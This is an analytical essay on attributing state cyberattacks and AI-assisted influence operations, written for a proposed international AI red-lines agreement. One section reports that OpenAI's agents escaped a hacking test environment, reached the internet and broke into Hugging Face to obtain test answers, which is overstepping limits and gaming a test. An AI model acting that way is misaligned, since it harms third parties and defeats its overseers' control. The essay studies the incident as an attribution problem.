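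The best clue linking the malware later called Olympic Destroyer to North Korea was unreliable. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, known as the Rich header, in many of the programs they build, listing the tools used. In one sample of the malware, this record exactly matched one from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared the record with the program that contained it and found that it described an older version of the tools than the one that had built the program. Someone must therefore have copied the record from Lazarus malware.

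The forgery failed because the attackers had changed one piece of evidence but not another that should have matched it. Better evidence came from Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, who connected the operation's servers to a domain that hackers had used in 2016 against American state election boards. A forger could hardly have faked that link in 2018 without having started two years earlier. American officials told the Washington Post within weeks of the attack that Russian military intelligence was responsible, and in October 2020 prosecutors charged six of its officers over this and other attacks.

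More than two and a half years passed between the ceremony and the charges. If an agreement had required a finding within a month, the accuser might have had to rely on the clues that the attackers had planted. AI probably makes such clues easier to plant, because a model can read published research about a group and write code in that group's style, but it can't give new servers a record of past use.

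### The refrigeration attacks: two suspects and no sign of AI

In the autumn of 2026 someone sabotaged refrigerators across Europe, and suspicion fell on Iran and Russia. On the night of October 11 to 12, attackers changed the defrosting settings at about 700 French sites, mainly supermarkets. Food spoiled, and at least 15 fires broke out. A second wave on November 1 and 2 hit businesses in at least 11 countries, as well as three sites of France's national blood service.

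On November 4 two pro-Russian hacker groups claimed the attacks, as anews reported in *2 pro-Russian hacker groups claim attacks on European refrigeration systems* (2026). The Kremlin called accusations against Russia ridiculous, according to Kitson (2026), in *Russia denies involvement in cyberattacks on European supermarkets*. Five days after the claim, France blamed Iran. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026) attributes the October attack to Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It offers four pieces of evidence but no confidence level:

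- The attackers' servers also surveyed industrial equipment made by Schneider Electric, with techniques that the unit had used since at least April 2026.
- The attackers found their targets with FOFA, a scanning tool that the unit habitually uses.
- CyberbanNews, a propaganda outlet associated with the unit, publicized the attack on October 13.
- There were traces of Farsi, Iran's main language, on the attackers' servers.

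The first item is the most valuable, although it is weaker than it looks. The shared servers link the refrigeration attack to the survey of Schneider equipment, but only similar techniques link that survey to Shahid Kaveh, and anyone can use FOFA. A propaganda outlet might publicize an attack that someone else carried out, and Farsi is as easy to plant as Korean clues were in 2018. The unit's record helps the French case more than some of the listed items do, because the unit had claimed a campaign in March and April that hit Israeli refrigeration equipment, among other targets.

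Paris prosecutors also cited network addresses linked to devices in Iran, according to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026). The government's report mentions Iranian addresses only for a separate 2024 attack by a different unit. The prosecutors may have had additional evidence, or someone may have mixed up the two cases. France's foreign intelligence service is one of the agencies behind the report, so the government may know more than it published.

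AsiaOne's *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026) places the attacks within the Iran war that began in February, which gave Iran a motive. But the war also makes Iran convenient to blame, and Russian hackers have operated under Iranian cover before. In 2019, British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over an Iranian group's servers and tools for its own spying. Nobody has produced evidence that Russians did the same in the refrigerator hacks.

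The case for attributing the sabotage to Russia is weaker. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) notes that everything the pro-Russian groups disclosed was already public. Even if their claim of responsibility were genuine, it would show only that two groups sympathetic to Russia did it, not that Moscow had instructed them. Romania's cybersecurity director doubted that any state was involved. The devices were open to the internet with default passwords, so DomainTools Investigations rated the method "trivial," usable by anyone who found the devices.

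France's attribution also covers only the first wave. As Martin observed in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026), the report doesn't discuss November. Iran could have carried out the first wave, and imitators who had read about it could have carried out the second. Yet by November 25, the headline of The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) attributed the attacks on Europe to Shahid Kaveh, a much larger claim than France's.

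On the published evidence, Iran is most likely responsible for the October attacks, but it is still unclear who carried out the November wave. If France is right about October, attributing those attacks to the Iranian state is legally simple, because the Revolutionary Guards are an organ of that state. The Korea Times' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026) quotes a supermarket owner's estimate that the costs in France could reach tens of millions of euros. A red line on AI would still not apply, because CERT-FR doesn't mention AI. The unit had scripts for finding and controlling industrial equipment since at least June 2024, which could explain how it reached 700 sites in a night.

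### An attack that nobody ordered

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the intrusion at first looked like the work of a very capable adversary. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an autonomous agent system that moved through several of the company's internal networks over a weekend. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and could reconstruct the attack in detail, but it didn't know which model was behind it and didn't name a culprit.

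Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

This discovery is a good example of independent evidence, because each company found its half before comparing it with the other's. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. When they called Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own investigation, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

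The attack on Hugging Face cannot be traced from the machines to a state through a human operator, because no person chose the target. OpenAI's staff set the test, but the agents picked Hugging Face themselves. Stokel-Walker reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026) that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, objected to calling the agents rogue, since they did what they were asked and cheated. There is also no state to name, because OpenAI is a private company and nothing suggests that the American government instructed it to attack anyone.

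If the agents had instead belonged to a Chinese developer that noticed nothing or kept quiet, Hugging Face would have seen an attacker on Chinese servers use previously unknown flaws, take over production machines and download four private code repositories. Many analysts would have wrongly called that state-sponsored espionage, perhaps with high confidence. A developer might well miss such an incident. In late June OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious scanning inside its research network, and the staff on call traced it to the same kind of test but advised that the test did not need to stop.

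Investigators of an autonomous attack should consider whether anyone ordered it before they ask which government did. What the attacker looked for can help, since an agent that escaped from a test might look for the test's answers, which a spy is unlikely to want. The developer's records are much better evidence. They would show what task the agents were given and whether the attack stopped when the developer shut down the test. A government that blames an escaped agent for an attack should be able to produce such records from before it was accused.

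## Attributing influence operations

An influence operation is a deceptive effort to sway opinion. Its operators conceal who is behind the posts but want people to see the posts themselves, while an intruder tries to hide the attack. Researchers can therefore collect much of the evidence of an influence operation without asking a victim for access. They can copy the posts, compare the wording and check when the accounts appeared. Finding the sponsor is much harder, as is determining which rule the operation broke.

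### How propaganda differs from intrusion

To attribute an influence operation, an accuser has to prove concealment as well as authorship. Breaking into a computer is usually wrong whoever does it, but states openly address foreign audiences every day through broadcasters and embassies. The content of a covert campaign may also be unremarkable. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, likely from China, that wrote comments blaming data centers for higher electricity prices, a view many Americans sincerely hold. The accounts deceived readers about who was speaking. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines such operations by whether the actors hide their "true identity or intentions."

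Concealment can be hard to prove even when the state responsible is obvious. Anthropic found four accounts whose users had Claude write material for Russian state media, including Sputnik and RT. Sputnik's link to Russia is well known, but its use of AI to write news doesn't by itself show concealment, because many newsrooms do the same. Some users did act deceptively by passing the same claim through several outlets so that it seemed independently confirmed.

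AI developers and social media companies see different parts of an influence operation. A developer can see someone plan a campaign and generate the posts, but loses sight of the campaign once the posts are published. The social media company can see the accounts and their audience, but not the prompts. A word-for-word match between a model's output and a published post can connect the two, as when Anthropic found a text written by Claude on Sputnik Africa's X account.

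Harm is the hardest thing to establish. A power cut leaves outage records, but to show that propaganda did damage, an accuser would have to show that it changed what people believed or did. Specialists have no agreed measure of this, and EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* found that they use different terms for it.

### Which red lines could apply

*Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the Global Call's French page, includes two examples of red lines that might cover influence operations. One is a ban on AI systems that pose as humans. To show a breach, an accuser would have to prove that an AI system interacted with people who thought it was human.

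A red line that binds only states would not cover the clearest example of this conduct in Anthropic's 2026 report, which has no known state involvement. People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist. They then used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know that AI was involved.

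The other example would ban AI systems that are used to manipulate large populations and whose powers of persuasion "demonstrably exceed human expert levels." It mentions coordinated influence operations against elections, but investigators can't tell from a campaign whether a model is more persuasive than human experts. They would need an experiment comparing the two. A state could also flood an election with posts from a mediocre model without breaching the rule.

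The World Economic Forum contributors also suggest a ban on AI-generated content that harms real people's reputations by portraying them falsely. An accuser could apply this ban to a single smear after proving that it was false and AI-generated. But without further limits, the ban would also cover a lot of ordinary domestic politics.

### The Meliorator bot farm

On July 9, 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 accounts on X and seized two internet domains to disrupt a Russian bot farm, a system for running fake accounts in bulk. Many of the accounts purportedly belonged to Americans. One supposed resident of Minneapolis posted a video of President Putin describing parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from Russian forces.

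The two domains gave investigators a good technical link between the accounts. Each account needed an email address, and the operators ran their own mail servers on the domains. When X emailed a verification code, the software read it from the server and entered it automatically, according to the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024).

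The link to the Russian government comes from affidavits, the sworn statements investigators give a judge to get a warrant. According to the affidavits, a deputy editor-in-chief of RT led the development of the software. In early 2023, an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, created a "private intelligence organization" with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members included RT employees and had access to the bot farm. If this is accurate, Russia's legal responsibility is easy to establish, because the FSB is part of the state. But a warrant requires much less proof than a conviction, and the department did not name the editor or the officer.

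Allied support also covers only part of the attribution. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies jointly published the FBI's technical advisory, which attributes the use of the software to affiliates of RT and doesn't mention the FSB. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Russian state-sponsored media organization leverages AI-enhanced Meliorator software* likewise refers to people affiliated with RT. The other agencies may well accept the FSB link, but in these documents only the United States asserts it.

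The evidence of AI use is the weakest part of the case. The software, called Meliorator, created three types of bot. The most active type had AI-generated profile photos and invented biographies. Another type had nearly empty profiles and mostly liked other posts. The most convincing type used data gathered from the web and had no connection to AI. The FBI traced the photos and biographies to Faker, a free programming library that mostly fills in made-up details from lists, and few people would call that AI. Meliorator could also tailor messages to a bot's persona, but the advisory identifies no language model. The bots generally avoided answering direct messages, so it would be hard to prove that an AI had posed as a human in conversation.

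The US Justice Department alleged that the operators had broken sanctions and money laundering laws by using and paying for American domain names, so its case didn't depend on the propaganda either.

### The Chinese law enforcement account

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT account that the company linked to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement." In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan included fake accounts that would attack her over immigration and the cost of living, and complaint emails from fictitious foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

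OpenAI's investigators could check parts of the status report online. They found posts on several platforms, from late October onward, with a rare Japanese hashtag mentioned in the report that means "right-wing symbiont." The match alone is only moderately good evidence, because anyone could copy a public hashtag into a fake report. But the user had described most of the campaign's themes about two weeks before those posts appeared, so the user very likely took part in the campaign or knew people who did.

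The link to the police is harder to assess. OpenAI didn't explain how it made the link, and "associated with" could describe an officer or a contractor. One of the user's reports took credit for a website that OpenAI had already tied to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese propaganda network. This supports the link, but it relies partly on Meta's similarly loose attribution of Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Savov reports in *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations* that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman saw no basis for the accusation.

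The user claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such operations, and that operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident. People reporting to their bosses have reason to exaggerate, so these claims need corroboration. The engagement figures for the user's unit are easier to believe because they are less flattering. The unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150, or under 0.3 percent, had received over 300 shares or comments.

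An accuser would have better evidence that Chinese police ran a covert campaign than that they used AI to run it. ChatGPT refused to help a user plan the campaign, and the work then moved to places where OpenAI had no logs. OpenAI learned what happened next only because the user had ChatGPT edit internal reports, a use that no proposed red line forbids. The posts that OpenAI found did not seem to come from its models. The user mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen models on local machines, but OpenAI could not confirm them.

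*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses, which exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

### GTG-04001: a radio station in Bangui

The investigation of GTG-04001 began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian networks in Africa. Its researchers had obtained two bills for basic subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, each for a little over €20. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) traces the email addresses on the bills to the Central African Republic coordinator of Politology, formerly the influence arm of the Wagner mercenary group. One bill was in the name of a Frenchman who had worked at the embassy in Bangui. Media outlets with links to Politology had smeared him.

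OpenAI found accounts that had mostly translated and summarized press reviews, which would rarely arouse suspicion. Anthropic, by contrast, found a Russian speaker using Claude to run much of the output of Radio Lengo Songo, a local station. All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) reports that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The operator told Claude to include pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and to remove signs that AI had written the text. Claude also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent." The operator also forged government documents, but Claude refused to help provoke action against real people by naming them as militants.

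The evidence about the operator is strong because the bills, the online accounts and Anthropic's investigation all point to Politology's local coordinator. Politology's link to Russia's SVR is less certain. The public evidence for it is mainly 1,400 pages of leaked Politology documents. According to All Eyes on Wagner, they show that the SVR took direct operational and financial control after Wagner's founder died in 2023. Anthropic repeats this assessment but published no evidence of its own about the SVR. Documents showing operational control would help meet the legal test for state responsibility, though an accuser would also want evidence of an instruction about the radio station.

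Even with that instruction, the case fits the proposed red lines badly. Claude wrote scripts and posts for people to use, and Anthropic doesn't report that Claude ever talked to a listener. Also, if only the country whose public was deceived could bring a case, perhaps nobody would, because the broadcasts supported the Central African government and the operator prepared material for the president's spokesperson.

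### GTG-54002: seventy news sites and no known client

Anthropic traced GTG-54002 to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, but could not trace it beyond the company. The operation used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake X accounts promoted them. The evidence that one operator ran the sites is very strong. The domains were registered from France within a ten-week period, and all the sites were hosted together. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

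The articles are only weak evidence of who paid for them. Anthropic saw signs that one or more customers might have a stake in the Congo conflict, but could not confirm this and found no evidence that any government directed the work. Articles about Congo usually favored its government, but there were only 318, less than 4 percent of the total. Anthropic also states that the network changed sides depending on who was paying, which goes further than its evidence because it identified no customers. The operators designed the articles to rank well in search engines, so some may have had no political client.

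The method an operation uses doesn't identify its client either. NewsGuard (2025) rated a similar network of 139 fake French news sites that used AI to write articles. The security company Recorded Future had concluded that the network's operator very likely had support from Russian military intelligence. Someone who saw only LKM's websites could easily have blamed Russia for them too.

If a client gives a hired firm its instructions by phone and the firm writes the prompts under its own name, the developer's logs show what the firm did but not its link to the client. Politology was also an intermediary, between the operator in Bangui and the Russian state, but leaked documents connected the two. No one has leaked LKM's documents. A firm's workers may not know who the client is either. In a Russian operation in Latin America, local researchers apparently believed they worked for a genuine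 research center, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

Investigators can sometimes identify the client behind an influence operation. Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts* reports that the French agency Viginum concluded a web marketing company had "likely" run a set of fake African news outlets as a subcontractor of African Initiative, a Russian organization. But guessing who the client is from who benefits can mislead investigators. Anthropic found that a Turkish company's platform had received a request for a million artificial views for Malaysia's prime minister. The company was also seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, so it may simply have wanted to impress a potential customer.

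LKM's contracts and bank records would probably settle the question, and French authorities could demand them with a court order. A red-line agreement could require each party to investigate such firms on its territory and disclose the firms' foreign government clients. This would work well when the firm is in a third country but badly when it is in the country under suspicion.

### How far the campaigns spread

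Developers usually rate the spread of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published with the Brookings Institution in 2020. Nimmo is now an investigator at OpenAI, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that the scale tracks how an operation moves between platforms and communities, so analysts can rate an operation without measuring changes in people's behavior.

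| Category | How far the content spreads | Examples from 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Kenyan political posts, with no evidence of government involvement |
| 2 | Several platforms or several communities, but not both | GTG-54002; the MEK-linked operation |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | An operation linked to UAE officials; a lone operator in Bangladesh |
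| 4 | Mainstream media | GTG-04001; a fake expert's pro-Russian articles in African news outlets |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | None of these cases |
| 6 | A government response or a call to violence | None of these cases |

GTG-54002 belongs in Category Two because its articles appeared on its own websites and X accounts, with no sign that real audiences shared them.

The Category Four rating for GTG-04001 is more debatable. Anthropic cites the daily broadcasts on Radio Lengo Songo, but Wagner created that station, so a broadcast there is closer to publishing on one's own website than to appearing in independent media. A better reason for the rating is that other local outlets carried the content, though this also needs checking because All Eyes on Wagner found lists of articles that Politology had paid media to publish. Anthropic gives no audience figure, but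 the scale doesn't require one.

### Whether a breach should depend on reach

A reach threshold is attractive because governments would waste a lot of time, and probably some goodwill, if they treated every failed operation as a breach. Most of the content that Anthropic found in these operations drew little or no authentic engagement, and the most popular video that OpenAI found from the campaign against Takaichi had four views.

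But reach depends heavily on things other than the sponsor's conduct. In a Russia-linked operation that OpenAI studied, one prompt produced seven tweets. One, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, received more than 150,000 views, while another, posted by an account with 827 followers, received 57. Under a threshold of 100,000 views, only the first would be a breach, although the same person ordered both. Defenders also affect reach. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within days, which would have benefited the sponsor under a reach threshold.

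Some of the most harmful operations don't need a large audience. The OpenAI user described a fake obituary and gravestone photos for a living dissident, which could distress the dissident's family even if few strangers saw them. Another operation, which Anthropic linked to UAE officials with high confidence, produced testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. Reaching a few dozen diplomats there might matter more than reaching a million viewers elsewhere. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* criticizes the Breakout Scale on similar grounds and proposes a framework that includes one-to-one conversations between people and AI. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* makes the same point about China, though OpenAI has an interest in showing that the operations it disrupts are important.

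It would be better to define the breach by conduct and use reach to decide how strongly to respond. A rule might read:

*A party must not use AI systems to run false personas or news outlets, or to write their material, in order to influence the public of another country while hiding the party's role.*

An accuser would have to prove the use of AI, the false identity, the foreign audience and the state's responsibility, but not that anyone believed the posts. To exclude trivial cases, drafters could set a minimum, such as 50 fake accounts or three months of activity. Investigators can often measure these, but they find it hard to separate real audiences from bots. GTG-04001 would probably breach this rule if the evidence about the SVR is sound. GTG-54002 would not, unless someone found a government client.

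Governments may not want such a rule, because some that complain about covert propaganda also produce it. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts to discredit China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines. The rule would have covered that campaign if AI had written the posts.

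## Putting the finding to a state that denies it

Only a government can bring a complaint under an agreement between states, so a company's finding has little formal weight until a government adopts it. The accused government nearly always denies the finding, and the other parties then have to decide whom to believe.

### From a company's report to a denial

The attribution of the Claude espionage campaign stalled early in this process. Anthropic named China, China complained that it had seen no evidence, and no government agency is known to have confirmed the attribution. The 2021 attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers didn't involve AI, as far as anyone knows, but its attribution went through every step.

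On March 2, 2021, Microsoft announced that a group it called Hafnium was breaking into Exchange servers, and assessed that the group was state-sponsored and operated from China. On July 19, more than four months later, the American government said with a high degree of confidence that hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security were responsible. Britain blamed Chinese state-backed actors. The European Union said only that the activity came from Chinese territory, while NATO acknowledged the statements some of its members had made. The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation a fabrication, said that the published technical details didn't form a complete chain of evidence, and accused the CIA of hacking China.

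The accusers had made different claims, although news reports commonly described them as a broad coalition blaming Beijing. The EU's wording would support a complaint that China had failed to stop hackers on its territory, which is much weaker than a complaint that China had sent them. Even the American phrase "affiliated with" leaves open whether the ministry ordered the attack. Under a red-line agreement, the accusers would have needed to settle these differences before filing a joint complaint.

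### Why governments confirm so few attributions

Governments publicly adopt only a small share of the attributions companies publish. They may lack evidence of their own, but they also have reasons to stay quiet even when they agree.

One reason governments withhold evidence when they accuse another state is that their best evidence often comes from spying. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures, citing similarities to earlier malware and overlapping network addresses. Many outside experts found this unconvincing. A month later the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been inside North Korean networks for years, which would explain the government's confidence. The government could have made a stronger case only by revealing where it was listening, and the leak to the Times revealed that anyway.

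Governments also wait for allies to join them, because a joint accusation is harder to dismiss as a dispute between two states. Waiting takes months, and the final text tends to include only what the most cautious ally will sign.

The third consideration is the harm an accusation could do in other areas, such as trade. Salt Typhoon is a Chinese hacking group that broke into American telephone companies and may have exposed data about nearly every American's calls. The American government seemed sure who was responsible. In January 2025 it sanctioned a Chinese company for direct involvement, and in August agencies from 13 countries named that company and two others in a joint advisory. Yet in December 2025 the administration paused plans for further sanctions because officials feared they would damage a trade deal, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, published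 by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS also points out that the administration's new cyber strategy doesn't name China as a priority threat, although the intelligence agencies called it the most active and persistent one in their 2026 assessment.

An outsider therefore can't infer much from a government's silence or from the lack of a penalty. The Salt Typhoon case also suggests a problem for any agreement enforced by attribution. A party that is confident of a breach may still decide that it would lose too much by saying so, and the accused state can give it more to lose by offering something valuable on another issue.

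### Warnings that accuse nobody

Agencies often avoid this problem by warning about a type of attack without accusing a government. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. It said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. These warnings can help a hospital decide what to fix. A treaty body can learn from them that attackers are using AI against the kinds of targets a red line might protect, but not whether any party to the treaty was responsible.

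Some warnings name a country but no particular attack. In April 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Britain, Germany, Japan and elsewhere warned that Chinese hackers had moved to large covert networks built from household devices. The warning helps investigators interpret later cases, because an attack through a home router in Ohio may have come from China. But a general habit doesn't breach a rule about particular acts, and an accused government would struggle to answer a charge with no date or victim.

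| Public statement | What it identifies | How it could help to show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| General warning, such as the FBI's in December 2026 | A method and the types of target | Shows that the conduct is happening |
| Country advisory, such as CISA's in April 2026 | A country and its usual methods | Helps to interpret evidence from later attacks |
| Attribution of an incident, such as the 2021 Exchange statements | An attack and those held responsible | Can support a complaint, if the wording is strong enough |

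An agency that issues a general warning may privately know which state is responsible, or it may be describing criminals or many unrelated attackers. A reader can't tell which from the warning, and so shouldn't name a state that the agency didn't name.

### What an accuser has to prove, and to whom

The UN experts who called for protecting critical infrastructure in their 2015 report also agreed that accusations that a state committed wrongful acts "should be substantiated," and that an attack's apparent origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. Another UN group repeated both points in 2021. Neither group specified how much evidence is enough or who must be allowed to see it.

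The United States and Britain hold that the law doesn't oblige them to disclose their evidence. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that a state may judge the facts for itself as long as it acts reasonably, and has no legal duty to reveal its evidence before responding. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, took the same view of disclosure in 2018. Two points support this position. The UN experts' wording is voluntary, and a state that retaliates against the wrong country is legally responsible for the mistake. But that responsibility is a safeguard only if somebody can later establish the mistake, which is difficult while the evidence is secret.

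International courts haven't settled on one standard of proof either. The International Court of Justice asks for "fully conclusive" evidence of the gravest charges, such as genocide, and has been less explicit about the standard for lesser ones. Its nearest precedents for a cyberattack involve naval mines, which also do their damage after whoever laid them has gone. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), British ships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court accepted that a victim may need to rely more on inference when the direct evidence is in territory the other state controls, provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

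The *Oil Platforms* case (2003) was less encouraging for accusers. An American warship had hit a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States showed that other mines in the area had serial numbers matching Iranian stock. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive." Malware that resembles a known group's tools is similar evidence. It is weaker in one respect, because anyone who obtains a program can copy it, whereas an Iranian mine has to be physically acquired before someone else can plant it.

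A court is unlikely to hear such a case between the United States and China, since neither accepts the International Court's general jurisdiction. A red-line agreement would therefore need its own standard of evidence. In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr proposed a reasonable minimum, that a government publicly accusing another should have to provide enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. France's report on the refrigerator attacks would partly meet this standard, because other investigators can examine the techniques it describes and look for the same servers, but Anthropic's original report on the Claude campaign would not. The agreement could also require more evidence for serious responses, such as sanctions, than for a request for an explanation.

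States are unlikely to agree on this at the UN soon. In July 2025 UN members decided to replace a series of temporary working groups on cyber security with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026. Because it decides by consensus, any government can block a standard, whether it expects to be accused or expects to accuse others and wants to keep its evidence secret. The forum appears to have produced no standard of proof or rule on disclosure in its first year. It did inherit a UN directory of diplomatic and technical contacts, so a government can at least look up whom to ask before it goes public.

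### China's accusations against the NSA

China also attributes cyberattacks to the United States. In April 2025, police in Harbin announced that they were seeking three people they accused of working for the NSA and attacking the Asian Winter Games, held in the city that February. They also accused two American universities of involvement. The police said the attackers targeted systems holding athletes' registration data, as well as energy, transport, water and communications networks in the surrounding province.

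The police named individuals, which made their claim more specific than those most Western companies make. But they published little that an outsider could use to connect those people to the attacks. China's computer virus response center had counted about 270,000 foreign attacks on the Games' systems, most of them from American addresses. That count is almost no help in judging whether the NSA was involved, because the NSA would probably avoid American addresses. The UN experts' caution about apparent origin also applies here.

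Chinese state media also quoted experts as saying that AI had evidently written some of the attack code and could write more during the attack. The case is relevant to a red line on autonomous attacks because, if the claim is true, AI may have chosen some of the technical steps without a person's approval. No one appears to have published the code, so other researchers couldn't look for the comments and errors that often suggest AI authorship, let alone determine whether a person was in control.

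China made a better-documented accusation in October 2025. The Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps China's standard time. Power grids, banks and communications networks depend on accurate time. According to the ministry, the intruders exploited a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service in 2022 to steal data from employees' phones, used stolen passwords to enter the center's computers in 2023, and then deployed 42 hacking tools. It said they also tried to reach the system that distributes high-precision time.

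China's national computer emergency team published a technical report on the tools. It described individual modules and found that some closely resemble DanderSpritz, a hacking framework that the NSA is widely believed to have built. It also noted that the attackers worked mostly during the night in Beijing, which is daytime in the United States. The report doesn't appear to claim that the attackers used AI.

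This is the kind of evidence that Western companies offer against China, and it has the same weaknesses. An unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published DanderSpritz in 2017, so other attackers could have adapted it. Activity during the day in Washington could also come from Brazil, where it is daytime too. Still, the report gives researchers technical evidence to examine, which is an improvement on China's earlier practice. Dakota Cary of SentinelOne argued in 2024 that China had mostly supported its accusations with old American leaks and had seldom published technical evidence of its own.

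| | Asian Winter Games | National Time Service Center | Claude campaign (GTG-1002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuser | Harbin police | China's Ministry of State Security | Anthropic |
| Accused | The NSA and three named people | The NSA | An unnamed Chinese state-sponsored group |
| Technical evidence about the attackers | Little beyond network addresses | Descriptions of tools; working hours | None in the original report; general reasons given later |
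| Evidence of AI use | Statements by experts | None apparent | A detailed account of logs that outsiders have not seen |
| Public confirmation by another government | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |

By these measures, the time center accusation has better evidence of who was responsible than the Claude attribution had when Anthropic published it, but the Claude case has far better evidence of what the AI did. A government that dismisses the Chinese report because its author is an interested party should expect the same objection to Anthropic's.

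### "What they do, we do too"

In May 2026, President Trump made China's general complaint much easier to believe. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Beijing, Trump told reporters that he had raised cyberattacks, that Xi had brought up American attacks in China, and that "what they do, we do too." CSIS calls this a surprising concession of parity.

In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice found that statements by senior officials are especially valuable as evidence when they acknowledge facts unfavorable to their own state. The remark fits that description, since it came from a president and made his own diplomats' job harder. It is also consistent with documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which indicated that the NSA had broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei.

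But the remark was brief and general. Trump didn't mention the Winter Games, the time center or AI, and may have meant only that both countries spy. It would be wrong to treat the remark as a confession to a particular operation, but Washington would be just as wrong to keep citing its own restraint as a reason to doubt China's reports.

A neutral government, say Brazil's or Switzerland's, could conclude that the two states accusing each other very probably break into each other's networks on a large scale. The accusations don't contradict each other, so a neutral government doesn't have to choose a side and believe everything it says. The denials are almost worthless as evidence, because each accused government would deny or decline to discuss an operation whether or not it had carried it out.

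The neutral government should also notice that the two sides' most serious accusations are similar. American officials say that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon has gained access to energy, water and communications networks so that it can disrupt them in a war. China says much the same about the NSA and the time center. Neither side has shown that these intrusions caused an outage. If a red line covered only actual disruption, both accusations could be true and both states could still be in compliance. If it also covered preparation for sabotage, both might be in breach, and each would have good reason to overlook the other's breach to protect its own access.

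For any single incident, the neutral government would still need evidence that it could check. Several proposals aim to provide that.

### Joint attribution

Allied governments can attribute an attack together, as they did with Exchange. If each has examined its own evidence, their agreement makes a mistake less likely. But often one ally does most of the investigating and shares a summary with the rest, so 13 signatures might represent one investigation and 12 decisions to trust it. A joint statement would be more useful if each government specified whether it had made its own assessment, reviewed an ally's evidence or was only expressing support. Governments already know which of these they did, so disclosing it would take little effort, though it would cause some embarrassment.

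Even an honest joint statement by American allies is unlikely to persuade China, or countries that see the dispute as a contest between blocs. A single signature from a country on good terms with both sides might persuade them more than another ten from NATO members. That country would take a commercial risk by signing, and it would first need to see the kind of evidence that intelligence agencies rarely share outside their alliances.

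### An independent attribution body

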